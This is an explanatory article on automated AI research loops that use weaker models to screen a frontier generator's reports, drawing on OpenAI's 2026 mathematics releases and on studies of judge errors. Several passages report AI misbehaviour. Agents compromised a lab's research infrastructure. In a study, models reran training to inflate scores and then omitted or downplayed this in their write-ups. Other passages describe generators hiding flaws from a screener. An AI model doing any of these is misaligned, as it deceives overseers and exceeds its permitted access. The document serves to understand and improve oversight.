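# Large-scale automated AI research loops with weaker models as screeners

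## What a large-scale automated research loop is

In a large-scale automated research loop, an AI model called the generator makes a very large number of attempts at research problems, and a cheaper, less capable model called the screener decides which attempts people will review. The generator is usually a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable in existence at the time. Each attempt covers the full process from idea to reported result. The results guide the choice of the next attempts, and the cycle repeats. The loop is recursive if its findings improve the models that later run it.

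Labs have reason to want such loops because models can now produce more research output than people can read. *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's essay on how it uses its own models, reports that human review of code has become a bottleneck and that employees now have far more new ideas and tools than the company can pursue. The output is likely to grow, since one lead agent can coordinate more than a thousand subordinate ones, according to *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for Anthropic's strongest generally available model. Labs have documented most parts of the loop separately, but as of December 2026 none had published an account of the whole loop with a weaker model as its screener.

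### One attempt, step by step

For example, a lab might want to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy with less compute. People set the problem by supplying working code, an existing method to beat, a compute budget and a definition of success.

The generator reads all this and an archive of earlier attempts, then proposes skipping training documents that the small model already predicts well. It writes the code and fixes it after a crash. Then it trains two copies of the small model, one with the change and one without. The copy with the change reaches the target with 6% less compute, and the generator writes a four-page report.

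The screener receives the report, perhaps with the code and logs, and scores it on criteria such as whether both copies got equally careful tuning, whether the gain is larger than the ordinary variation between runs, and whether someone has already published the idea. It gives the report 8 out of 10. The lab's cut-off is 7, so the report goes through. Thousands of others from the same day score below the cut-off, and no person opens them.

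A researcher then spends half an hour on the report and notices that the generator trained each copy only once. She orders four repeats, and the gain shrinks to 2%, which is small but real. Her note goes into the archive, where the generator will find it in the next round. The lab assigns two hundred new attempts to variations on document skipping and drops a less promising line of work. If the lab later uses the method to train its next generator, the loop becomes recursive.

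Most of this sequence exists. *The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that proposes ideas, discards those too close to published work, writes code with up to four repairs after a failure, runs up to five rounds of experiments and writes a paper. A language model then reviews the paper, and the idea and the review go into an archive for the next round. The human stage appears in a later account of the system, *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026). To prepare three machine-written papers for a conference workshop, the researchers picked the most promising outputs at each stage by hand, checking whether the idea suited the workshop, whether the code ran and did what the idea required, and whether the formatting was correct. The weaker screener is missing, since the 2024 reviewer ran on GPT-4o, a frontier model at the time.

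### Origins

Attempts to automate discovery go back at least to the 1970s, but these loops descend most directly from program search with automatic scoring. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, paired a language model with an "evaluate" function, code that scores candidate solutions. Their system, FunSearch, showed the model some of its best programs so far, asked for a better one, scored the answer and repeated this about a million times. It found a set of 512 points in an eight-dimensional grid with no three in a line, larger than any known before. The team chose a fast model over a slower, better one, which worked because the evaluator discarded every program that failed to run or gave an invalid answer. The AI Scientist (August 2024) extended the loop to work that no short program can score. It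 produced whole machine-learning papers for less than $15 each and used a language model to evaluate them. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) continued program search with automatic scoring, using a small, fast model for breadth and a large one for depth. A loop with a weaker screener reverses FunSearch's division of labour, since its generator is expensive and its screener can be wrong.

### Why use a weaker model as the judge

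The most obvious reason to use a weaker model as a screener is price. Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5.2 (a token is a piece of text, often part of a word). Its *Claude Haiku 5.5* page lists prices of $0.10 and $0.50 for its small model, for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens. Suppose a report with its code and logs runs to 50,000 tokens and a verdict to 1,000. Fable would then cost 44 cents per verdict and Haiku about half a cent, or $44,000 against $550 for 100,000 reports. Haiku's price is five times higher for longer prompts, which narrows the gap from 80 times to 16. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Luna differ in price by a factor of 100. These are list prices, and a lab's own costs will differ.

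How much the saving is worth depends on what an attempt costs. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) makes explicit that the cost of AlphaEvolve's automatic evaluators grows with the number of attempts, but the cost of generating attempts grows with it too. If an attempt costs $15, a 44-cent verdict from the strongest model adds 3%. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave each agent 3,000 GPU-hours, worth thousands of dollars. At that scale, a lab could have its best model read every report several times. Cost alone is therefore a reason to use a weak screener mainly when attempts are cheap and very numerous, or when the judge has to read a lot per attempt.

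Limited computing power is another reason to use weaker models as screeners. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) calls computing power a "gating factor" for progress and says it may matter more as other bottlenecks ease. When a lab uses its strongest model to judge attempts, it has less computing power left for that model to make new ones.

A separate screener may also catch mistakes that the generator would repeat when reviewing its own work, though the evidence suggests that labs should not expect much from this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 349 models to about 12,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with about 13% expected from random guessing. The overlap was larger between models from the same company and between models that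 were both accurate. If a lab screens its flagship model's work with its own budget model, their shared origin would increase the overlap, while the budget model's lower accuracy would reduce it.

Cheap judges show the same pattern. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared two very cheap models that return only probabilities over a fixed set of answers with ordinary language models that cost 16 to 357 times as much. The tasks included grading chemistry answers and learners' essays. Each cheap model did significantly worse in at most 6 of 27 comparisons. But where one of them, Jev, was most confidently wrong, the costlier judges gave the same wrong verdict 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if the errors had been independent. A lab could therefore save money with cheap judges, but costlier ones may not catch their most confident errors.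 Grading an essay against a rubric is much easier than judging new research, though, so these results may not carry over.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that model judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after controlling for accuracy. One Qwen judge rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a Llama model 67%, although the Llama model was more accurate.

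A weak screener may not understand the work it judges. Kim and colleagues found a simple form of this problem when they used one model's answers as the key for grading other models. Each judge underrated models more accurate than itself, because it marked correct answers as errors whenever its own answer was wrong. A screener chosen to be weaker than the models it judges is in the same position, and is most likely to underrate attempts whose results differ from what it would predict.

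The usual argument for using weaker models as screeners is that checking work is easier than doing it. Romera-Paredes and colleagues built FunSearch on this idea, since many mathematical problems are hard to solve but easy to evaluate. They had a program that computed the score, but a research report comes with no such program, so a screener must look for signs such as a fair comparison, enough repeats, and conclusions that match the logs. A modest model can probably check many of these. It is harder to judge from the report whether the central idea is correct or worth anything. How much a screener's mistakes matter will also depend on how rare good attempts are.

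### Screeners and monitors

Besides the screener, a lab may have another model, called a monitor, read the same attempts for misbehaviour such as cheating, deception or unauthorised access. A screener judges only whether a result is correct, new and useful, so a good one would rightly pass a sound result from an agent that had broken into the lab's systems. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it then paused part of its training and extended its monitoring.

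The two jobs overlap when bad conduct produces bad science. Owen and Bye asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a better training technique. Both models struggled, and both reran nearly identical training runs to raise their scores by chance. This is probably a case of reward hacking, which means raising a score without doing what the score is meant to measure. According to the transcripts, both models recognised that the reruns would inflate their results. Fable 5 described them as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's write-up left them out. A screener that saw only the write-ups would have had little evidence of the problem, but a monitor that read the transcripts would have seen the models admit it.

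The monitor also has to read the attempts that the screener rejects. A lab can ignore the results of a dull attempt, but it still has to check it for misbehaviour, because an agent can break the rules even if the attempt fails.

### Assistance, automation and recursion

The phrase "automated AI research" can mean several things. In the mildest sense, a person runs the project and hands parts of it to a model. Much of the current use at labs works this way. OpenAI found that a researcher had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

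In a stronger sense, a loop runs many attempts by itself. People set the problem and the measure of success, and agents do the rest. Anthropic reports one such project, in which people chose the problem of whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one and wrote the scoring rubric. Agents then proposed hypotheses, tested them, shared findings with other agents working in parallel and tried again, for 800 cumulative hours.

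The use of AI is recursive when its results help to build later AI models, regardless of how much of the work people do. FunSearch ran about a million samples with hardly any human involvement, but the point sets it found did not improve any language model. A programmer who uses an AI assistant to fix a lab's training code helps to build the next model, although no automated loop is involved. AlphaEvolve was both automated and recursive, but the return was small. It ran on Google's Gemini models, and Google DeepMind used it to speed up one calculation in Gemini's architecture by 23%, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

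Full recursive self-improvement is a much stronger idea than an automated research loop. Anthropic defines it as an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with complete autonomy, and says the company has not reached that point. At OpenAI, too, people still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. A loop in which people choose the problems and read the results that pass screening can be recursive and still be far from full self-improvement.

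### Which parts of AI research the loop covers

*Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, divides the work at a frontier lab into six phases and more than sixty tasks. It is based on O\*NET, a database that breaks about 1,000 American jobs into tasks, but whose entry for computer researchers is too vague to show what AI has taken over. The paper rates each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does it from end to end with little or no human involvement. At 2, AI assists while a person leads, and at 4, AI completes most of the task while a person supervises. The inner steps of an automated loop need ratings of 4 or 5. The table shows the six phases, with the contents that OpenAI lists for them, alongside the roles in a loop.

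| Phase | What it includes | Who does it in the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to put resources | People choose problems and budgets; the screener chooses what people see |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications | The generator |
| Build | Code and datasets | The generator |
| Run | Training and test runs, hardware, serving models to users | The generator runs its own experiments; hardware and serving stay outside the loop |
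| Analyse | Experiments, models, deployment, outside work | The generator interprets, the screener scores, people check what passes |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status, decisions | The generator writes the report; people pass on decisions |

The loop thus covers design, building, most of the writing-up, and the experimental part of running and analysing. Humans still do most of the deciding. This is consistent with OpenAI's breakdown of its own agent use by these phases, in which high-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote.

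A screener nevertheless moves some of the decisions to a machine. According to Anthropic's essay, people are still better at judging which problems matter, which results to trust, and when an approach is a dead end. Sorting thousands of reports requires an initial judgement about which results to trust. In this design, the weaker of the two models makes that judgement, and the attempts it rejects normally get no further review.

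## Large runs that labs have described

The fullest public account of a frontier model working on thousands of research problems comes from mathematics. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and published hundreds of the resulting papers. It had described two smaller runs earlier that year, one on ten set problems in February and one that yielded ten published results in August. OpenAI's posts about these runs don't describe a weaker model sorting a stronger one's output. The closest they come is a remark about ChatGPT in the February post. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) also mentions mathematical advances from Anthropic and Google.

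### The October 2026 mathematics release

OpenAI began training the model on August 28, 2026. By September 21 the model had solved more than 100 long-standing open problems, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. On October 6 the company released 722 manuscripts on GitHub.

OpenAI tested the model on unsolved problems because its models had outgrown its existing mathematics benchmarks, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, which draws on the repository. The manuscripts form 372 families of related results. A family can include a main result, its consequences, companion arguments and alternative proofs, so the number of manuscripts overstates the number of separate discoveries.

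OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that an average result took roughly as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the high-compute version of its chatbot. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, very roughly estimate this at 1 to 20 million tokens, or $100 to $1,000. If the unsuccessful attempts cost as much as the successful ones, the whole run cost between $400,000 and $4 million.

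OpenAI told Scientific American that it produced nearly every paper by the same procedure, a single prompt to a single agent, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. The blogger thezvi (2026) quotes part of the prompt in *New Math from OpenAI*: even for an open problem, "the intention is that you should resolve it and present a full solution." Free Press Journal lists two exceptions, a result about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function and a proof of one case of the Hodge conjecture. People also edited the zeta paper to make it easier to read. The MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland told Scientific American that outsiders should treat the single-agent claim as unverified until they can run the model themselves. His objection is to the claim about how the model found the proofs, not to their correctness.

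A month earlier, OpenAI had instead used the same model to run a large swarm of agents on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, at a reported cost of millions of dollars, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. The swarm needed 88 hours to solve it. Leech and colleagues refer to swarms of 10,000 agents. A lab with a large budget can thus put thousands of agents on one problem or one agent on each of thousands of problems. The second choice produces far more finished papers for people to read.

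Mathematics suits this kind of run better than AI research does. The problems are already stated exactly, the model can test its answer without training anything, and a computer can check a proof written in a suitable formal language. An attempt in AI research usually ends in a measurement, which can be wrong because of chance, poor tuning or cheating. The October release is still the best available record of generation at this scale, because OpenAI published the number of problems it posed and the average cost along with the results, and has kept a public history of corrections. Without the number of problems, readers could not tell whether the 372 successes came from 400 problems or 40,000.

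### From 4,000 problems to 372 families

OpenAI's post does not explain how the company chose what to publish. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* describes the manuscripts as the results that OpenAI judged significant enough. That suggests at least two filters, one for correctness and one for importance, but neither the post nor the press coverage names a model that applied them or gives the number of people who did.

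Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives a success rate of about 9%. Leech and colleagues contrast this with a rate of 45% in an earlier OpenAI announcement, which may have covered a different set of problems. They also report that OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases, so full solutions would make up about 6% of the problems posed. These figures are only a rough guide to the base rate, the share of attempts that are good before any screening. The model may have solved further problems that OpenAI thought too minor to publish, and some published proofs may be wrong.

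It would help to know what the model returned for the other 3,600 or so problems. If it reported that it had failed, a simple program could have sorted the results. If it returned a confident but faulty proof each time, a person or a system had to find the one good paper in every ten or eleven, and the bad ones would have looked much like the good ones. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) points out that OpenAI has not released data on which problems the model could not solve.

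The model that generated the proofs did at least some of the filtering itself. OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning for ten results, and thezvi concludes from them that the model spent a large part of its effort on verification. Self-checking will filter out some bad proofs, but not those where the model makes the same mistake again when checking.

Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify every step of a proof, provides a stronger check. About 42% of the main results had a Lean version, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). Hindustan Times counted Lean code for 127 of the 372 solved problems, or 34%. The two outlets may define a solved problem differently, or OpenAI may have added proofs between the two reports. Either way, more than half of the main results were released without a Lean version, so OpenAI did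 not require one. The company said in the repository that some of the results without one could contain errors.

Lean confirms that a proof establishes its formal statement, but a mathematician still has to confirm that the statement means the same as the original problem. Leech and colleagues wrote on October 10 that nobody had yet done this for the release. This check is much less work than reading the proof. It matters more for long general arguments than for a single counterexample that a reader can inspect, and only 78 of the 372 results were counterexamples.

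Errors turned up within a day, and on October 7 OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts after someone found a sign error in a proof and revised fourteen others, Techno-Science reports. The three withdrawn manuscripts came from a group without Lean proofs. The seventeen make up 2.4% of the manuscripts. thezvi argues that the model's verification must be quite good, because many mathematicians would love to find a mistake and would have found more by then. This argument is reasonable for the famous results, which attracted many expert readers at once, but weaker for the rest, because many of the papers run to over 100 pages and readers had only a few days to check them.

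Some papers were also hard for experts to follow. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior mathematician who looked up one of his favourite problems and found the paper so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. The article's author also asked GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, about the release. Sol's reply called at least one of the high-profile results "a serious hallucination" and advised against circulating it as a proof without a full expert audit.

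This is only an anecdote, but it is the closest thing in the record to a test of a weaker model on the October papers. Sol was right to reject the result if the proof was wrong, but if the proof was sound, a lab using Sol as its screener could have lost a major discovery. The mathematician's reaction suggests that people could also reject a sound proof when it is badly written.

At $100 or more per result, saving money on the screener gives a lab little reason to accept that risk.

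### First Proof and the ten Astra results

In February 2026, eleven mathematicians published First Proof, a set of ten research problems whose solutions they had not published. OpenAI tried all ten with a model that was still in training and posted its attempts on February 14. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* quotes the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who thought six of the proofs were probably correct, including the one for problem 2. A week later, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reduced the number to five, because the organisers' commentary and further analysis by other mathematicians had convinced the company that its proof of problem 2 was wrong.

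People did most of the filtering in this run. For some problems they chose the best of a few attempts. They sometimes suggested that the model retry a promising strategy, and after hearing from experts they asked it to expand or clarify parts of some proofs. Pachocki admitted that the method left much to be desired. OpenAI also arranged a back-and-forth between the internal model and ChatGPT "for verification, formatting, and style." The internal model was presumably the stronger of the two, so a weaker model did help check a stronger one's research, though its role was closer to editing than screening. The post does not name the version of ChatGPT or report that ChatGPT's verdict ever decided which proofs people saw.

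The post also leaves open whether ChatGPT checked the faulty proof of problem 2. If it did, either it missed the error or people overruled it. Even with expert feedback and only ten problems to consider, OpenAI's staff misjudged one of the six proofs they thought most likely to be right.

In the organisers' own trial, systems including GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deepthink produced confident proofs for all ten problems, but only two held up under expert review, according to The Sociable. A screener that relied on the generator's confidence would have passed eight bad proofs. Models have improved greatly since February, so the ratio probably does not apply to the October run, but it shows why the missing data on failures matter.

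On August 1, OpenAI published ten results from an internal version of Astra, its next major model at the time. They included better upper limits on how densely spheres can fill high-dimensional space and a proof that non-sofic groups exist. (These are groups, a basic structure in algebra, that simpler finite structures cannot approximate in a certain way.) *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* estimates that the tokens needed to find all the solutions would have cost roughly $2,000 at the prices of OpenAI's Sol model. OpenAI's wording refers to the total, but Willison (2026), in a piece with the same title, read the figure as a limit for each problem, which would make the total up to ten times higher.

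Willison also noticed that OpenAI had not disclosed how many problems it had tried without success. The $2,000 therefore indicates how cheap a success can be once a lab knows which problems the model can solve, but not how much it costs to find ten such problems. The October release, with its 4,000 problems, is more informative about the cost of finding them.

The August results were checked more uniformly than the October ones. People used the model to turn its arguments into manuscripts, and the model then wrote a Lean proof for every result. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) describes a file in the release that lists twelve main statements, with each one's location in the code and the axioms it relies on. A mathematician can check whether the Lean versions match the real problems by reading those twelve statements instead of 249 pages. The file gives the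 review status as "agent-reviewed", which noze takes to mean that peer review had not yet begun.

### The dispute over credit

Within days of the August release, mathematicians raised objections that Lean could not have detected. Experts in Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* said that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without proper citation. Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University said that the sphere-packing proof depended on an argument from a 2016 paper he co-wrote, and he accused OpenAI of research misconduct. Francesco Fournier-Facio of the University of Cambridge and colleagues traced the key step in the proof about non-sofic groups to two papers from 2016 and 2019.

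OpenAI originally claimed in its announcement that the problems had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade, but later changed the wording. Fournier-Facio thought that the company's mathematicians had tried to give proper credit in the paper, and blamed its publicity for the exaggeration. OpenAI replied that it took responsibility for the correctness of the results, met the usual standards for human mathematicians and would make small updates to the paper. It had also argued in the announcement that putting human names on a proof generated entirely by AI would misrepresent how it was produced.

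Miller's charge of misconduct implies intent, and the article offers little evidence of that beyond his own view that the pattern looked systematic. The complaint that earlier papers contained key steps is stronger, because it is much more specific and OpenAI's change of wording supports it. The episode shows that a screener in a research loop has to judge novelty separately from correctness. Both proofs passed a strict mechanical check, and it took specialists who knew the literature to recognise where the ideas had come from.

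### Outside experts

OpenAI had used outside reviewers before. In May 2026, one of its internal models disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points in the plane. External mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper to explain it, according to OpenAI's *model disproves discrete geometry conjecture*. That approach works for a single result, but few fields could supply enough experts to do the same for 372 families at once.

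For the October release, OpenAI consulted experts mainly about how to publish. After the Navier–Stokes announcement, 28 Fields medalists had signed an open letter against the labs' use of open problems as benchmarks. They feared that this would close off lines of inquiry without producing new understanding, and more than 8,000 colleagues joined them, Hindustan Times reports. OpenAI then approached several mathematicians about an external advisory board, but they set up an independent group instead, as AGMAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* explains. It has nine unpaid members, including Timothy Gowers and Edward Witten. In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Hairer (2026), another member, adds that they signed nothing limiting what they can say in public beyond ordinary confidentiality requirements.

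AGMAI asked mathematicians what a responsible release would look like and received over 600 replies. Its recommendations, in *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), included publishing the model's name, the prompts and the computing costs. OpenAI gave an average cost but no model name. Leech and colleagues found prompts for ten of the proofs, while Engadget reported that OpenAI had not released the prompts it used. AGMAI also asked labs to stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models. OpenAI declined, arguing that such tests help it develop better tools for scientists.

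The group did not act as a final reviewer and has not endorsed the findings. In a statement quoted in *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026), its members called the publication "the beginning, not the completion" of the work of human understanding. Much of the human review therefore fell to mathematicians outside OpenAI, who could start only after the papers were public. A lab that ran the same process on its own unpublished AI research would not have this outside review.

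### Whether the results reach later models

OpenAI has not said that it used any of these proofs to build or train another model. The most likely candidate is a theoretically faster method for multiplying large matrices, an operation that takes up much of the computing in AI. The method lowers the exponent for how the work grows with matrix size from about 2.37 to 2.25. But the analysis that thezvi quotes had found no case where it was faster in practice. AlphaEvolve's smaller improvement to one of Gemini's calculations did more for AI development, because Google could use it immediately.

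The runs may help with model development in another way, since OpenAI used them to test models before release. In February, the researcher James Lee watched the internal model solve two of the First Proof problems at first and, by OpenAI's estimate, at least three more as training continued. A lab can use scores like these to check whether its training methods work, but this is ordinary evaluation and does not make the runs recursive.

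| Run | Generator | Attempts | Screener | Human review | Do results feed a later model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Proof, February 2026 | Internal OpenAI model, still in training | Ten problems, with several attempts at some | People chose the best attempts; ChatGPT helped with verification | Experts gave feedback; organisers and other mathematicians found problem 2 wrong | OpenAI reports no such use |
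| Ten Astra results, August 2026 | Internal version of Astra | Ten published results; OpenAI gave no number of failures | Lean checked all ten; OpenAI names no AI screener | People prepared the manuscripts with the model; specialists challenged the credit after publication | OpenAI reports no such use |
| Mathematics release, October 2026 | Unnamed internal frontier model | About 4,000 problems; nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent | The model checked its own work; Lean covered about 42% of main results; OpenAI names no separate AI screener | OpenAI chose what to publish; outside mathematicians began reading after publication | OpenAI reports no such use |

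## What a weaker model can and cannot screen out

What people get to read depends on the base rate and on the screener's sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of good attempts that the screener passes, and specificity is the share of bad attempts that it rejects. No lab has published these figures for a screener in a research loop, so the following example uses invented ones.

### Precision and the base rate

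Suppose a generator makes 10,000 attempts, of which 1% are good, and the screener has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%. It passes 80 of the 100 good attempts and 495 (5%) of the 9,900 bad ones, so people receive 575 reports. The share of these that are good, called the precision, is 80/575, or 13.9%. At half an hour per report, people need about 288 hours to read them, compared with 5,000 hours for reading everything.

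In general:

precision = (base rate × sensitivity) ÷ [base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × (1 − specificity)]

When good attempts are rare, specificity matters much more than sensitivity. A screener that caught all 100 good attempts but passed 5% of the bad ones would have a precision of 17%. If it caught 80 and passed 1% of the bad ones, its precision would be 45%. The base rate matters just as much. At the roughly 9% success rate of OpenAI's October run, the original screener's precision would be 61%.

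At ten times the volume, the screener passes 800 good attempts and 4,950 bad ones. Precision is unchanged, but reading the reports now takes people 2,875 hours. If the lab still has only 288 hours, its staff can read a tenth of the reports and will find about 80 good ones, as before. The lab gains nothing from the extra 90,000 attempts unless it can use the screener's scores to choose which reports to read first. It could instead raise the cut-off, but for staff to get 400 good attempts among the 575 reports they have time to read, the screener would have to reject 99.8% of the bad ones.

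The extra attempts may also be worse than the first ones, for instance because the generator has already tried its most promising ideas. If none of the extra attempts are good, the base rate drops to 0.1% and precision to 1.6%, and people spend over 2,500 hours finding the same 80 results.

Making more attempts at a single problem does not get around this limit. Suppose a lab samples many attempts and submits a random one of those that pass. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) proves that the chance of submitting a correct answer equals the precision multiplied by the chance that at least one attempt passes. With enough attempts, at least one almost always passes, so the success rate levels off at the precision, 13.9% in the example. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) had made a similar argument about programs that pass imperfect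 tests. It also showed that if a wrong program does harm, the best number of attempts is often below ten, even when attempts are free.

### Missed results

The 20 good attempts that the screener rejects are much harder to count than the 495 bad ones it passes. Reviewers find the bad ones as they work, but the missed ones are among 9,425 rejects that nobody reads. A researcher who checks 200 rejects at random will find 0.4 good attempts on average and has a 65% chance of finding none. Even if she finds none, the rejects could still contain about 140 good attempts (at the 95% confidence level), which is more good attempts than the screener passed. For a 95% chance of finding even one of the 20, she would have to read about 1,300 rejects, which would take 650 hours, more than twice as long as reading everything that passed.

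A lab can measure missed results with fewer resources by planting attempts that people already know to be good. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a similar test that planted 100 errors in papers to see how many of them AI reviewers would catch. Planting a hundred good attempts would show the screener's sensitivity to within about 8 percentage points. One weakness is that known good results may be easier to recognise than new ones. The planted-error study has a similar problem, since the errors that AI reviewers are bad at catching could be the most common and important ones.

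Wrongly rejecting a correct result does more harm when the lab makes fewer attempts at each problem. Iyengar studied an AI agent that fixed bugs in real software while a language model judged its repairs. When the agent had one attempt per bug, requiring a score of at least 0.5 from the judge lowered the share of bugs fixed from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the judge rejected some correct repairs and the agent could not try again. Iyengar's planning method set a strict cut-off only when there were at least four attempts per bug. In a run that attempts most problems only once, like OpenAI's October release, each wrong rejection could lose the result altogether.

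### Resubmission and optimisation against the score

A generator may be able to resubmit rejected attempts. If each verdict is independent and a bad attempt has a 5% chance of passing each time, its chance of passing at least once in four submissions is 1 − 0.95⁴, or 18.5%. With up to four submissions per attempt, nearly all of the 100 good attempts pass, but so do about 1,836 bad ones. Precision falls to 5.2%, and people need 968 hours to check the attempts that pass.

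In practice the verdicts won't be independent, since a screener that has rejected a report once will probably reject it again. Resubmitting the same report is therefore less dangerous than calculated. Rewriting it is more worrying, because a generator given the reasons for rejection can remove the visible signs of a flaw without fixing it.

Choosing the highest-scoring attempts from a large pool has a similar effect, even if each attempt gets only one verdict. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) simulates this with a correlation of 0.5 between score and real quality. Picking the top-scoring candidate out of 4,096 gave about half the improvement a perfect scorer would have given. In this setup, the winner's score is about 3.6 standard deviations above average, but its quality is only about 1.8 above. For a winner picked from ten candidates, the figures are about 1.5 and 0.8. As the pool grows,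 the winner's quality improves, but the gap between its score and its quality widens.

A different kind of error can make quality fall as the pool grows. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example with three possible outputs. Two are common, with true acceptabilities of 0.9 and 0.6. The third occurs 2% of the time and has an acceptability of 0.4, but a spurious feature gives it the highest score. A single random output has an average acceptability of 0.74. Picking the top-scoring output out of four raises the average to 0.84, because that is usually the best output. But a pool of a hundred usually contains the rare bad output, which is then picked, so the average drops to 0.47.

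Gao and colleagues measured this effect in 2023 with reward models, which are trained to predict human ratings. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that they found the gap between score and real quality grew predictably as optimisation got stronger. Retraining the reward model on new human feedback slowed this growth, but helped less each time. The survey also covers later theoretical work showing that, for a broad class of methods that select among finished outputs, real quality inevitably rises and then declines as optimisation gets stronger.

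Real scorers can fail in this way on one task and not on another. Iyengar compared two ways of selecting answers. One picked the answer with the highest combined score from many scorers, and the other accepted answers that a single language-model judge approved. On a set of competition maths problems, the combined score did better, with 86% to 93% correct against about 81% for the judge. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it did worse, with about 43% correct against 46% to 49%.

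In a research loop, this pressure can build up even if nobody trains the generator on the screener's scores. If the archive that the generator reads favours attempts that passed, the generator will gradually produce more of what the screener lets through. Human reviewers' notes on the reports counteract this, but the reviewers see only part of the output. The pressure is stronger if the lab also trains the generator on the passed attempts.

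### What a weaker model can check

A weak model can be a good screener when it relies on something more reliable than its own judgement. A proof checker is the best case, because the weak model only has to run it. The model can also rerun an experiment and compare the numbers, though this can use as much computing power as the original. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (2026) contrasts mathematics and program search, where checking a candidate takes almost no resources, with biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. AI research falls in between, since some experiments take minutes and others need a full training run.

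*VeriHarness* (2026) explains why a verifier no stronger than the generator can still find the generator's errors. The verifier can compare several attempts that disagree, concentrate on one claim at a time, and make checks the generator skipped, such as looking up a source or repeating a calculation. An error still gets through if the verifier doesn't check the claim that contains it.

Software tests are less reliable than proof checkers, and they miss a larger share of a stronger model's mistakes. Iyengar found that 31% of the wrong programs written by GPT-4o passed a standard set of tests, compared with 1.5% of those written by the much weaker Vicuna-7B. Stroebl and colleagues found that a weak model's passing programs are still more likely to be wrong than a stronger model's. Both can be true because a weak model writes so many more wrong programs that even the small fraction that pass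 can outnumber its correct ones.

The same problem affects model judges. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models check one another's answers. One judge rejected 68% of the wrong maths answers from a small Llama model but only 17% of those from a stronger Qwen model. Weak generators made obvious mistakes, such as contradicting themselves, whereas strong ones tended to carry an early mistake through a coherent argument. With a specificity of 17%, the screener in the example would be useless because it would let through more than 8,200 bad attempts.

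This is a particular danger in a recursive loop, where the generator improves while the screener may stay the same. Recalibration can help if the screener gives scores. Iyengar found that wrong answers from a stronger generator passed a fixed cut-off more often with 16 of 19 reward models, but adjusting the cut-off for each generator removed the difference. A lab should therefore measure its screener again whenever it changes the generator. A pass-or-fail test has no cut-off to adjust, so the lab would have to write better tests.

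Weak models also judge poorly when they have to work out the answer themselves. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao et al., 2026) compared the cheap judge Jev with GPT-6 Astra. Jev came within three points of Astra wherever the text contained enough to settle the verdict, for instance when checking an answer against supplied evidence. It trailed by 7 to 28 points on expert knowledge, code, mathematics and logic puzzles. It also trailed by 13.5 points when the wrong answer was written more elaborately than the right one, which is a bad sign for screening polished research reports.

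Kim and colleagues found that a judge's own mistakes can also make it reject correct work. On Zhou and colleagues' harder problems, the judge had made a mistake in its own comparison solution in 39% of its wrong rejections. A stronger judge does not always help much more than a weaker one. On very hard problems, and on answers from strong generators, neither GPT-4o nor a 7-billion-parameter model helped much.

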